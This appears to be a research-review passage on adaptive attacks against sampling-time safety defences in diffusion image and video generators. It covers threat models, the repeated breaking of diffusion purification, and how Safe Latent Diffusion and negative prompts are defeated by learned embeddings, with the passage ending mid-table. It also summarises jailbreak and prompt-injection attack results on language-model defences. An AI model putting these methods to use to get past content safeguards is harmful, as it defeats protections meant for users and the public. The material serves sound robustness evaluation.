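# Adaptive attacks on inference-time safety methods for diffusion image and video generators

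## How safety methods act during sampling, and what makes an attack adaptive

Many AI image and video generators use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture or clip remains, usually following a written prompt. Developers train these models on vast datasets scraped from the internet. As Kim and Qi note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the models can therefore reproduce copyrighted artistic styles, explicit content and private material that nobody meant them to produce.

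Developers can respond with concept erasure, which alters a generator, usually its weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does), so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. An inference-time defence, also called a sampling-time defence, leaves the weights unchanged and acts while the model generates the image or video. Such defences are easy to add to an existing model, but they leave it able to produce the unwanted concept, so an attacker needs only an input that gets around the defence. Knowing how the defence works makes that input much easier to find.

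### From noise to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model, later made popular. The design uses a text encoder, a denoiser and a decoder to turn a prompt, such as "a lighthouse in the style of Van Gogh", into an image.

The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, the text embedding, with roughly one vector for each word or piece of a word. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match captions with pictures. The open video model Wan uses umT5 instead, according to its developers' report, *Wan* (2025).

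The denoiser, the large network that does the generating, works on a latent rather than on pixels. The latent is a smaller grid of numbers that a separately trained autoencoder produces by compressing pictures. This saves computation, because the denoiser has to run many times in a row and each run over full-size pixels would take a lot of it. Wan's latent has one eighth of the video's height and width and about a quarter as many frames, so an 81-frame clip at 1280 by 720 pixels shrinks to 21 frames of 160 by 90.

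Developers train the denoiser by adding a known amount of random noise to the latent of a real picture and scoring the network on how closely it predicts that noise. During generation, the sampler, which is the procedure that runs the denoising loop, starts with a latent of pure noise. At each step, the denoiser uses the current latent, the step number and the text embedding to predict the noise, and the sampler removes part of it. The slightly cleaner latent is then the input to the next step. The text embedding enters through cross-attention layers, which let each region of the latent draw on each vector of the prompt. When the loop ends, the decoder (the other half of the autoencoder) turns the final latent into pixels in a single pass.

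Recent video models use a transformer, the type of network also used in chatbots, as the denoiser. The transformer cuts the latent into patches across space and time and passes them through a stack of blocks. The values passed between blocks are called hidden states. Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pulling The REINS* that the early denoising steps fix the overall content and coarse motion, while later steps mostly refine local appearance. This gives a defence a reason to act early. Some video models, such as Wan2.1, predict a velocity instead of noise. The velocity is the difference between the clean latent and the noise (*Scaling Zero-Shot Reference-to-Video Generation*, 2025). The loop around the network is much the same.

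### Classifier-free guidance

With a single prediction per step, the output often follows the prompt only loosely. Nearly every text-driven generator discussed in the safety literature corrects for this with a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. The network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler combines them:

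ε̃(zₜ, c) = ε(zₜ, ∅) + w · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, ∅)]

Here zₜ is the latent at step t, c is the text embedding, and ∅ is the null condition, which represents an empty prompt. The network predicts the noise ε(zₜ, c) with the prompt and ε(zₜ, ∅) without it. The guidance scale is w, and the sampler uses the guided prediction ε̃.

The bracket is the direction in which the prompt moves the prediction. When w = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction. When w is above 1, it moves the prediction further in that direction, so images follow the prompt more closely but vary less. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight smaller by one.) A single network can make predictions both with and without the prompt because developers blank out the prompt at random during training. The experiments in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used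 50 steps and a scale of 7.5, which are ordinary values for Stable Diffusion. At two predictions per step, that makes 100 predictions per image, not counting any that a safety method adds.

### Where a defence can step in

An inference-time defence can intervene at four points in this process:

- At the text embedding, it can edit the vectors before the denoiser receives them, for instance by removing the component that points towards a painter's name.
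- In the guidance term, it can add to the formula a further direction that pushes each step away from an unwanted concept.
- In the hidden states or latents, it can shift the network's intermediate values, or the half-denoised latent itself, towards values typical of acceptable output.
- At the finished output, a classifier can inspect the decoded image or video and withhold it.

Prompt filters reject or rewrite a request before sampling starts. Deployed systems typically stack several such layers, according to *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026). A classifier on the output needs only the image, while interventions inside the generator need access to its internal representations. *DiSCO* (2026) notes that this makes them harder to move from one architecture to another.

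The denoiser can still generate a Van Gogh sky, wherever in the sampling process the defence acts. Editing the embedding targets the usual ways prompts encode the style, so a prompt that encodes it differently may be unaffected. An output classifier works however the prompt encoded the style, but it fails when it mislabels the result. Evaluating a defence therefore means finding out how many other ways there are to get the style past it, and how much work it takes to find one.

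### What the attacker knows, can change and can spend

A defence's robustness can only be judged against a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, also includes the attacker's goal, which for an image generator might be to get a Van Gogh pastiche from a system that suppresses his style. The guide argues that without a threat model, a proposed defence is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Some papers let the attacker change only the typed prompt, while others allow direct changes to the text embedding, and sometimes to the starting noise as well.

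The basic division in attacker knowledge is between white-box and black-box access. White-box attackers can read the model and the defence and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the result. Black-box attackers see only outputs or refusals. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds a grey-box case specific to diffusion, in which the attacker cannot read the weights but can collect the intermediate result of each denoising step.

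Carlini and colleagues want testers to assume that the attacker understands the defence, even where access is otherwise black-box. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a designer should not count on keeping the design secret. A defence may still hold small secrets if the defender can easily replace them and no attacker can extract them by querying. Random numbers that the system generates anew on each run would qualify.

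In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) deliberately give the attacker a large computing budget. They think a defence should not count as computationally secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack set is a fixed list of adversarial prompts, usually made against other models, that a tester reuses on a new defence. An adaptive attack is designed against one particular defence after that defence is fixed, using knowledge of it or feedback from it to bypass it.

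An attacker can be adaptive without white-box access. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) studies AI agents that browse the web. Its adaptive attacker could only query the defended agent, and used the responses to refine the attack over up to ten rounds. The study separately considers an attacker who reuses web pages optimised against another agent and never queries the target.

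An attack that broke one defence is not necessarily adaptive when used against another. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the published classifier defences they examined, although almost all had been through tests that their designers considered adaptive. A common fault was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one.

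Researchers can test image generators with ready-made lists of attack prompts, such as the MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell collections, which Kim and Qi name among the resources for testing robustness. Both come from earlier work on attacks, and their prompts were included because they worked against some other system, often after an optimiser had tuned them to it. If a new defence blocks 95 per cent of such a list, it may block every way of producing the concept, or it may only catch prompts that resemble these, or disrupt some quirk of the older system on which they relied. The score is the same in all these cases, but the outcomes differ completely once an attacker starts responding to the defence.

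Testing more prompts does not fix this, because attackers do not sample at random. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack succeeds, while an attacker has to demonstrate only one that does.

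The best measurements of the gap come from language models. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer forbids) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads). For most of these defences, the original papers reported attack success rates (the share of test cases in which the attack worked) near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90 per cent for most of the 12. Two of the defences mark or repeat parts of the prompt. A benchmark's static attacks succeeded against them in as little as 1 per cent of cases, but a search that adapted to them succeeded in more than 95 per cent.

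*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. Defences with low attack success rates under static attack failed in up to 50 per cent of cases under adaptive attack. The static rate covers 420 attacked cases and the adaptive rate covers a subset of 40 vulnerable ones, so the choice of cases may account for part of the difference.

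None of these experiments involved a diffusion model, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages from one. But the flaw in the test still applies, because it does not depend on what the defended system produces. A static list is still useful for ruling out weak defences, since failing on old prompts is enough to show that a defence is inadequate. Carlini and colleagues accordingly treat resistance to non-adaptive attacks as necessary but not sufficient.

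### Three attackers, and the claims that fit them

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can switch the defence off by editing the code, without a clever prompt. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, recall that the first Stable Diffusion release came with a filter for explicit images, which users could easily disable because the code and weights were public. They consider guidance-based defences just as easy to circumvent for a user who has the weights. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) calls the easy removal of input and output classifiers the main challenge for open-weight models.

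For video, this attacker is an ordinary user. Kundu and colleagues observe that most open-weight video models lack built-in safety mechanisms. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes external safety filters on open-weight models as trivial to disable. It also counted Reddit discussions of several generators and found that, for the open Wan2.x models, discussions of not-safe-for-work content outnumbered the rest by 1.39 to 1. Open weights may soon extend to a top-ranked model as well. According to 爱范儿's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的MAGI-2* (2026), a hands-on review by a Chinese technology outlet, MAGI-2 ranked first for image-to-video generation on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and its maker, Sand.ai, plans to release the weights.

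An inference-time defence is not robust against someone who can edit the code. Its developers can still claim that the model behaves better by default, which helps the many users who leave the defence on and would rather not see unsafe material. Protection that remains after the model is downloaded has to come from the weights or the training data. Gandikota and colleagues proposed concept erasure as this kind of protection, although *Evaluation without Generation* cites numerous studies that found weaknesses in it.

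Other attackers can read the whole system but can change only its inputs. If a service runs a public model with a published defence, an outsider can rebuild both on their own machine, refine a prompt there for as long as they like, and then submit it. *AEGIS* (2026) tests this kind of adaptive attacker, who knows which internal components the defence steers and alters the prompt to avoid activating them. Experts disagree about how realistic such access is. Kim and Qi call access to the diffusion model's internals rare in practice, whereas Wei and colleagues consider white-box conditions common in the open-source community, where people share code and trained models freely. Wei and colleagues' view is more convincing for video generators with public weights.

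A robustness claim is strongest when the defence has been tested against a white-box attacker. A defence that survives a thorough white-box attack should also survive black-box attackers who have the same inputs and budget but know less. Carlini and colleagues stress that surviving black-box attacks does not imply surviving white-box ones. The claim must specify the attacker's inputs, because a defence may withstand someone who can only type prompts, and so can reach only the embeddings that prompts produce, but fail against someone who can insert any embedding directly. The attack must also be competent, since a defence can hide or distort the gradients an attack uses (gradient masking), which can make the attack fail even though harmful inputs still exist.

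People who can only query a hosted service can still mount an adaptive attack, because the pictures and refusals they get back from one attempt can guide the next. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) argues that most existing attacks use this feedback only coarsely, and that a refusal, a block and a sanitised picture each carry different information about the defence. Attackers can also prepare offline with a substitute model. Kim and Qi describe methods that optimise prompts against CLIP alone, without using the target diffusion model.

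When attackers can only query a system, they cannot remove its defence, and the operator can limit their attempts, withhold scores and close their accounts. A claim that a defence resists such attackers should therefore state how many queries they made, what the system returned each time, and the share of target requests on which the attack eventually succeeded. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who receive the system's numerical scores from those who receive only its final output, and a result for the second group does not cover a service that reveals scores. The result also stops applying once the operator publishes the weights and the defence, because anyone can then read and edit the system.

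## Diffusion purification, an earlier sampling-time defence whose robustness scores fell

Diffusion purification is a defence that uses diffusion sampling to protect image classifiers rather than image generators. It guards against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier give the wrong label. Researchers have repeatedly attacked the defence since 2022, and each better attack has lowered its robustness scores.

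### Adding noise to remove an attack

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a version called DiffPure. It adds a moderate amount of random noise to the incoming image, runs a diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to the classifier. Neither network needs retraining. The noising step is

x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ε

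Here xₐ is the incoming image, ε is random noise, and t\* sets how far the image moves towards pure noise. As t\* rises, α(t\*) shrinks and less of the original remains.

An adversarial change is small and local, so the noise should drown it out while the outline of a cat survives. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as noise accumulates. Too much noise erases the cat as well, so t\* has to stay fairly small. The proof does not establish that the two kinds of image are alike enough at such a small t\* for the defence to work, so researchers have to test that experimentally.

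Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, their attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 (written ℓ∞, 8/255). Under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, DiffPure scored 70.64 per cent. The best comparable classifier defended by adversarial training, which means learning from adversarial examples, scored 65.24 per cent. On ImageNet, a harder collection of larger photographs, DiffPure scored between 40.93 and 44.39 per cent at a limit of 4/255, again ahead of its rivals.

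These tests were adaptive. The attacker knew the defence, computed gradients through it and averaged them over 20 random runs.

### Why the sampler was hard to attack

A white-box attack on a classifier changes the input in repeated small steps, following the gradient of the classifier's error. If the input is purified first, the gradient must also be computed backwards through every denoising step. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes three obstacles to this. First, DiffPure calls a deep network hundreds of times, so the gradient passes through thousands of layers and can shrink to nothing or explode. Second, ordinary software stores every intermediate result, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Third, the purifier draws new noise on each run, so a change that causes a misclassification on one run may not do so on the next.

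Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation instead of storing the steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how accurately a numerical solver handles the equation.

When Nie and colleagues replaced random denoising with a deterministic version of the same process, robust accuracy fell from 70.64 to 39.86 per cent, although accuracy on clean images rose slightly. This hinted that the high score depended on randomness, because removing it should have lowered robust accuracy much less if the denoiser had only been removing the attack. Nie and colleagues took the result as a reason to add more randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that purifiers use randomness to evade effective attack directions and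 lack the ability to remove the perturbation.

Randomness offers real protection if no single altered image can fool most of the random runs. But an attack can also fail because the randomness kept it from getting a good gradient, and the two cases look the same in a table of results.

### Gradient masking and the history of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues described this problem four years before DiffPure. They examined nine defences presented as robust to white-box attacks at a 2018 machine learning conference. They found that seven relied on gradient masking, and they broke six of those completely and the seventh partly, within the limits each defence's designers had set.

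They traced the masking to three causes. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation with no usable derivative or its arithmetic is unstable. Stochastic gradients change with the defence's random choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. Diffusion purification has the second and third by design, and it later turned out that faulty test code had often caused shattered gradients too.

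Athalye and colleagues also proposed that attackers average the gradient over many runs to deal with randomness, and use BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) to deal with a step they cannot differentiate. BPDA runs the defence normally in the forward direction but replaces that step with a simpler function when computing the gradient. For a purifier, this function usually returns its input unchanged, since a purified image should look much like the original.

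BPDA became a common test for purifiers, but it is a poor test of those that use diffusion. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 81.45 per cent under BPDA and 46.84 per cent under an attack that differentiated through a shortened version of the sampler.

BPDA was an adaptive attack against the defences of 2018, but it was not designed for diffusion samplers. Tramèr and colleagues had found this kind of reuse to be a common fault when they broke thirteen defences in 2020. They reported that the share of new defences with adaptive tests had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They needed no new techniques to break the thirteen, and their successful attacks were simpler than those the defences' designers had tried. No single attack would have worked on all of them, so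 Tramèr and colleagues think adaptive testing cannot be automated.

### What the later evaluations corrected

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method for computing gradients with a surrogate, a version of the sampler that removes the same total noise in few enough steps to differentiate directly. They attacked DiffPure with projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient and pulls the image back whenever it exceeds the limit. The same defence had a robust accuracy of 74.38 per cent against adjoint gradients but only 46.84 per cent against surrogate gradients. AutoAttack, the field's usual benchmark, was weaker than plain PGD here and left DiffPure at 63.60 per cent.

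Kang and colleagues tested DiffPure with a different attack, which stores only the images between denoising steps and recomputes one step at a time during backpropagation, so memory use stays nearly constant. The attack also pushes each half-denoised image away from its counterpart in the noising phase, which provides a useful signal in the middle of the chain. DiffPure's score fell to 46.88 per cent on CIFAR-10 and dropped by between 10 and 13 points on ImageNet. The two groups' CIFAR-10 results were within a tenth of a point of each other despite their different methods, which is strong evidence that DiffPure's original score was high because the attack used to test it was weak. *ADBM* (2024) also judged the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient.

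Averaging gradients over random runs assumes that one alteration can fool most of them. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue in *DiffHammer* (2024) that this often fails for purifiers, because some runs are vulnerable to one alteration and others to a different one, so the average gradient suits neither group. Their attack estimates which runs share a weakness and gives those more weight. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it cut DiffPure's average robust accuracy to 42.54 per cent, compared with 52.73 per cent for PGD with ordinary averaging.

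Earlier tests purified the final attacked image once and recorded the classifier's label. Someone trying to get past a login check can submit the same image repeatedly, and the purifier will draw new noise each time. If an image succeeds with probability p on each try, it succeeds at least once in N tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. An image that succeeds on one try in five will therefore get through at least once in ten tries about 89 per cent of the time.

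Wang and colleagues therefore purified each image ten times and counted the defence as beaten if any of the ten labels was wrong. DiffPure's score dropped to 22.66 per cent. Part of that drop came from the purifier itself, which sometimes damages an image. Under the same rule, accuracy on clean images fell from 90.98 to 76.56 per cent. The attack's effect is the drop from 76.56 to 22.66 per cent, which is still large.

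**Errors in the test code.** Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in all the existing implementations of exact gradients. In some, rounding could make the backward pass evaluate the denoiser at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Others left out the gradient that flows through guidance terms. DiffHammer's code contained a faulty version of Lee and Kim's surrogate. With these errors fixed, standard AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's score to 17.19 per cent under the worst-of-ten rule. On ImageNet at 4/255, with eight purifications per image, the scores for DiffPure and a related purifier ranged from 12.11 to 21.09 per cent.

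Kassis and colleagues also tried a fairer way to use a random defence, classifying ten purified copies of each image and taking the most common label. This raised DiffPure's robustness score on CIFAR-10 to 39.45 per cent.

| Evaluation of DiffPure (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255) | Attack | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | One purification | 70.64% |
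| Lee and Kim | PGD, surrogate gradients | One purification | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack | One purification | 46.88% |
| Wang and colleagues | DiffHammer | Average of ten | 42.54% |
| Wang and colleagues | DiffHammer | Worst of ten | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Worst of ten | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Majority of ten | 39.45% |

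The first three rows use a smaller classifier than the rest, but this matters little, since DiffPure's original score with the larger one was 71.29 per cent. The scoring rule matters far more. Better attacks on a single purification account for roughly half of DiffPure's 53-point drop between the first and sixth rows, and counting repeated attempts accounts for much of the rest.

The two most recent attacks in the table rest on different explanations. Kassis and colleagues argue that accurate gradients are enough, making DiffHammer's selective weighting unnecessary, because the denoiser is a neural network that an attacker can steer to produce images the classifier gets wrong. Their results only partly support this. With corrected gradients, DiffHammer did clearly worse than the plain attack against one purifier under majority voting. It did better against DiffPure under the worst-of-ten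 rule, reducing robustness to 10.16 per cent, compared with 17.19 per cent for the plain attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, but this one amounts to 18 of the 256 test images.

The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input image only as guidance. Its designers had reported robust accuracy above 92 per cent. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a second time, which standard software does not do by default. The attack in the original test therefore had no meaningful gradient. When Kassis and colleagues supplied one, robust accuracy fell to between 2.73 and 4.3 per cent. Those figures follow a very severe rule that counts the worst of 128 purifications, but accuracy was still below 28 per cent under majority voting.

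### Different limits and newer purifiers

DiffPure kept some protection under majority voting, so Kassis and colleagues tried a different kind of alteration. Most attacks alter pixels individually, and the purifier's noise easily masks such changes. Their low-frequency attack spreads smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, and it reduced the robustness scores of the purifiers they tested to between 0 and 3.13 per cent, even under majority voting. The attack limits a measure of how different two images look to a person instead of keeping to the 8/255 limit, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others. It is still a reasonable test, because Nie and colleagues had presented resistance to unseen kinds of attack as one of DiffPure's advantages.

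*TARO* (2026) proposes a newer purifier and reports that it stays substantially more robust under the low-frequency attack, which reduced the robustness scores of two standard purifiers to 0.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. This result is encouraging, but the attack was built to break earlier purifiers, and the history of BPDA is a reason to withhold judgement until TARO has been tested against an attack built to break it.

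Keeping the purifier secret may not help much either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, built attacks on one public diffusion purifier and tried them on others without querying those systems or reading their gradients. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time on average. All the purifiers were paired with the same classifier, so an attacker who also had to guess the classifier could expect a lower success rate.

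### Signs that an attack was too weak

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect gradient masking:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
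- Raising the limit on the change does not raise the success rate.

They caution that the list may not catch every case, and it missed the problem with DiffPure. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, DiffPure scored about 83 per cent against two black-box attacks and 70.64 per cent against the original white-box attack, which is expected to lower the score more. Doubling the limit from 4/255 to 8/255 also lowered the score, as expected. DiffPure therefore passed both checks, even though its score was some 24 points too high. The absence of warning signs is thus only weak evidence that a test is sound, although the presence of one is good evidence that it has failed.

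Tramèr and colleagues' cases give further reasons for suspicion, based on how the tester built the attack. The attack may leave out part of the defence, especially a preprocessing step. The tester may have chosen an objective that the attack could satisfy perfectly without fooling the classifier. Or the tester may have tried only one optimisation method, although a black-box search sometimes succeeds on a function that is hard to differentiate.

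They also found that many defences made adversarially trained classifiers less robust, despite claims that the combination was stronger. Purification had the same effect in the *DiffHammer* experiments, although Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure improved such classifiers. One classifier that scored 60.0 per cent alone averaged 51.75 per cent with DiffPure in front of it, under the strongest attack.

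### What carries over to image and video generators

Attackers of text-to-image models face almost the same difficulty in computing gradients. To optimise an input, they have to differentiate through a long, random sampling chain, which includes any defence that edits the guidance or the latents. If the tester's code drops the gradient at the defence, the defence will look robust for the same reason MimicDiffusion did. This mistake is especially likely with defences that compute their correction from a gradient. Kassis and colleagues expect video purifiers to share the weaknesses they found, though their experiments covered only still images.

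Repeated attempts matter at least as much for generators, because each run normally starts from new noise. A user who wants a Van Gogh pastiche can keep generating images until one appears. Majority voting, which restored part of DiffPure's score, has no obvious equivalent when the output is an image rather than a label.

There is no sound way to convert a purifier's robust accuracy into a forecast for a generator, because the attacks have different limits and goals. A CIFAR-10 attacker can change a given photograph only within a tiny distance, and scores are comparable because every tester uses the same distance. Someone attacking a generator can rewrite the whole prompt, which gives them much more room, but words are harder to optimise than pixel values because they cannot change by small amounts. The generator attacker's goal is also narrower, since a Van Gogh pastiche has to look like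 a Van Gogh, whereas any wrong label counts as a success against a classifier in these tests.

A generator's output also has no correct answer to compare it with. Attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier are easy to score because each photograph has a known label, such as "frog". Whether a picture imitates Van Gogh is a matter of degree, so a person or a model has to judge it. If a model does, its mistakes become errors in the attack success rate, and an attacker who optimises against it may find images that it counts as successes but a person would not.

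Some of the warning signs therefore need adapting for generators. An attack on a classifier should always succeed if it can change the image without limit, because the attacker can substitute a different picture. The nearest equivalent for a generator is an attacker who can choose any text embedding and any starting noise. If that attacker cannot obtain the style even though the weights can still produce it, the tester should suspect a flaw in the attack before crediting the defence.

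## Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts against learned embeddings and optimised prompts

Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) are early inference-time defences for image generators, and both change the guidance formula. A negative prompt describes something that should not appear, and the sampler steers away from it. SLD corrects only the parts of the latent that seem to be moving towards a forbidden concept. Both make a concept much rarer when a user asks for it by name, but researchers have defeated both by optimising the input, using either vectors that correspond to no word or prompts that anyone could type.

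### Two changes to the guidance formula

Classifier-free guidance starts from the prediction for an empty prompt and moves it in the direction of the written prompt. With a negative prompt, the sampler puts a description of the unwanted concept, n, in place of the empty prompt:

ε̃(zₜ, c, n) = ε(zₜ, n) + w · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, n)]

The term in brackets now points from the unwanted concept towards the requested image, so a guidance scale w above 1 pushes the prediction away from n. The sampler still makes two predictions per step, so the defence adds almost no computing time.

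The formula can also take this form:

ε̃(zₜ, c, n) = ε(zₜ, c) + (w − 1) · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, n)]

If the prompt and the negative prompt are both "church", the bracket is zero and the sampler uses ε(zₜ, c), the prediction for a church without the emphasis that guidance usually adds. A negative prompt therefore weakens a direct request but may not cancel it.

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, kept the empty prompt and added a third prediction at each step. This prediction uses a safety concept, s, which is a written description of everything the system should avoid. SLD subtracts a safety term, γₜ, inside the guidance bracket:

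ε̄(zₜ, c, s) = ε(zₜ, ∅) + w · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, ∅) − γₜ]

γₜ = μₜ · [ε(zₜ, s) − ε(zₜ, ∅)] + m · νₜ

The bracket in the second line is the direction in which the safety concept would move the prediction. The weights μₜ, one for each number in the latent, determine where SLD opposes that movement. To set them, SLD subtracts the safety prediction from the prompted prediction, number by number. Where the result is below a threshold λ, the weight is the size of the difference multiplied by a large safety scale, up to a cap of 1. Everywhere else the weight is zero, which leaves that part of the image alone. (The formula that Schramowski and colleagues printed has a maximum where their text describes a cap. Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, write it as a minimum, which fits the text.)

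The last part, m · νₜ, is a momentum term that carries over a running average of earlier safety terms, so corrections that keep pointing the same way grow stronger. During a warm-up period at the start of sampling, SLD builds up momentum but makes no correction, so that the image's composition can form. The safety term therefore depends on the prompt, the current latent and every earlier step, whereas a negative prompt applies the same rule throughout.

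Schramowski and colleagues used a single safety concept throughout, a list of twenty terms including cruelty and vandalism. They proposed four strengths of Safe Latent Diffusion and tested them on I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion. They generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it.

| Defence | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold λ | Momentum weight m | Images flagged on I2P |
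|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 39% |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | – | 18% |
| SLD-Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| SLD-Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% |
| SLD-Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% |
| SLD-Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% |

At the Max setting, almost every weight reaches the cap of 1. Without momentum, the formula then becomes ε(zₜ, ∅) + w · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, s)], which differs from the negative-prompt formula only in its first term. Schramowski and colleagues observed that SLD-Max often behaves like a negative prompt. They concluded that negative prompts suppress inappropriate content less well than SLD, but their figures support this only for the Strong and Max settings.

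The 9 per cent for SLD-Max is roughly the rate at which the classifiers flag acceptable images by mistake, so the true figure may be close to zero. But some prompts do much worse than the average. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that if someone tried 25 of the prompts without a defence, the worst one could be expected to have 96 per cent of its images flagged. SLD-Max reduced this only to 60 per cent. The users who wrote these prompts also had no defence to get around, so I2P measures how SLD handles ordinary requests and gives little evidence of how it would handle an attacker who has read the formula.

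### Learned embeddings that allow for the defence

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, attacked both defences along with five methods that edit the generator's weights. Their attacker can read the weights, knows which defence is in place, and has a small set of example pictures of the suppressed concept and a moderately large computing budget. The attacker is not allowed to change the weights, since anyone who could would retrain the model on the pictures. Pham and colleagues describe this as close to a white-box setting.

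The attacker can also insert any vector into the text encoder's vocabulary, including vectors that match no existing word. Someone typing prompts into a website cannot do this, and people who run the model themselves could switch the defence off. The attack is therefore most useful for testing whether the defence blocks the concept itself or only the usual words for it.

Pham and colleagues started from textual inversion, a technique for adding a new word to a generator's vocabulary without retraining the generator. A user supplies several pictures of a particular object, such as a teapot. The software adds noise to the pictures, has the network predict the noise, and adjusts only the new word's vector until the predictions are good. The user can then put the new word in a prompt and get pictures of that teapot. Pham and colleagues used pictures of suppressed concepts instead, and call their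 versions of the technique Concept Inversion.

Ordinary textual inversion recovered concepts from the five models with edited weights but did not defeat negative prompts, and Pham and colleagues had a similar problem with SLD. The results differ because weight edits affect every prediction the network makes, so a vector tuned on that network is also tuned to get around the defence. Negative prompts and SLD act outside the network, when the sampler combines several predictions. Textual inversion uses only one of those predictions, so it finds a vector that means "church" without accounting for the step that steers the image away from churches.

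Pham and colleagues changed the objective to include that step. For negative prompts, they looked for a vector that makes the defended sampler's combined prediction match what an undefended sampler would predict for the concept's name. Setting the two formulas equal shows what such a vector, v, has to achieve:

ε(zₜ, v) = ε(zₜ, n) + (1 − 1/w) · [ε(zₜ, n) − ε(zₜ, ∅)]

At the common guidance scale of 7.5, the vector has to move the prediction about 1.87 times as far from the empty-prompt prediction as the word "church" does. In effect, the vector encodes an exaggerated church, which the defence reduces to a normal one. No single vector can satisfy the equation exactly for every latent, but the results show that an approximate solution is good enough.

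SLD was harder to include because its momentum makes each safety term depend on all the earlier ones, and storing them all would take too much memory. Pham and colleagues therefore calculated the term at only some steps. They noticed that more memory gave a better approximation and a better attack, so an attacker with more resources might do better than their results suggest.

They tested the attack on ten easily recognised object classes. For each, they generated images with the object's name and with the learned vector, and used a standard image classifier to check whether the object appeared. The table gives the share of images in which the classifier recognised the object, for five of the classes and for the average of all ten.

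| Object | No defence, name | Negative prompt, name | Negative prompt, learned vector | SLD-Medium, name | SLD-Medium, learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 79.6% | 25.4% | 78.4% | 20.6% | 72.0% |
| Chain saw | 68.6% | 4.0% | 82.8% | 0.8% | 86.6% |
| French horn | 99.3% | 62.4% | 99.0% | 17.0% | 97.6% |
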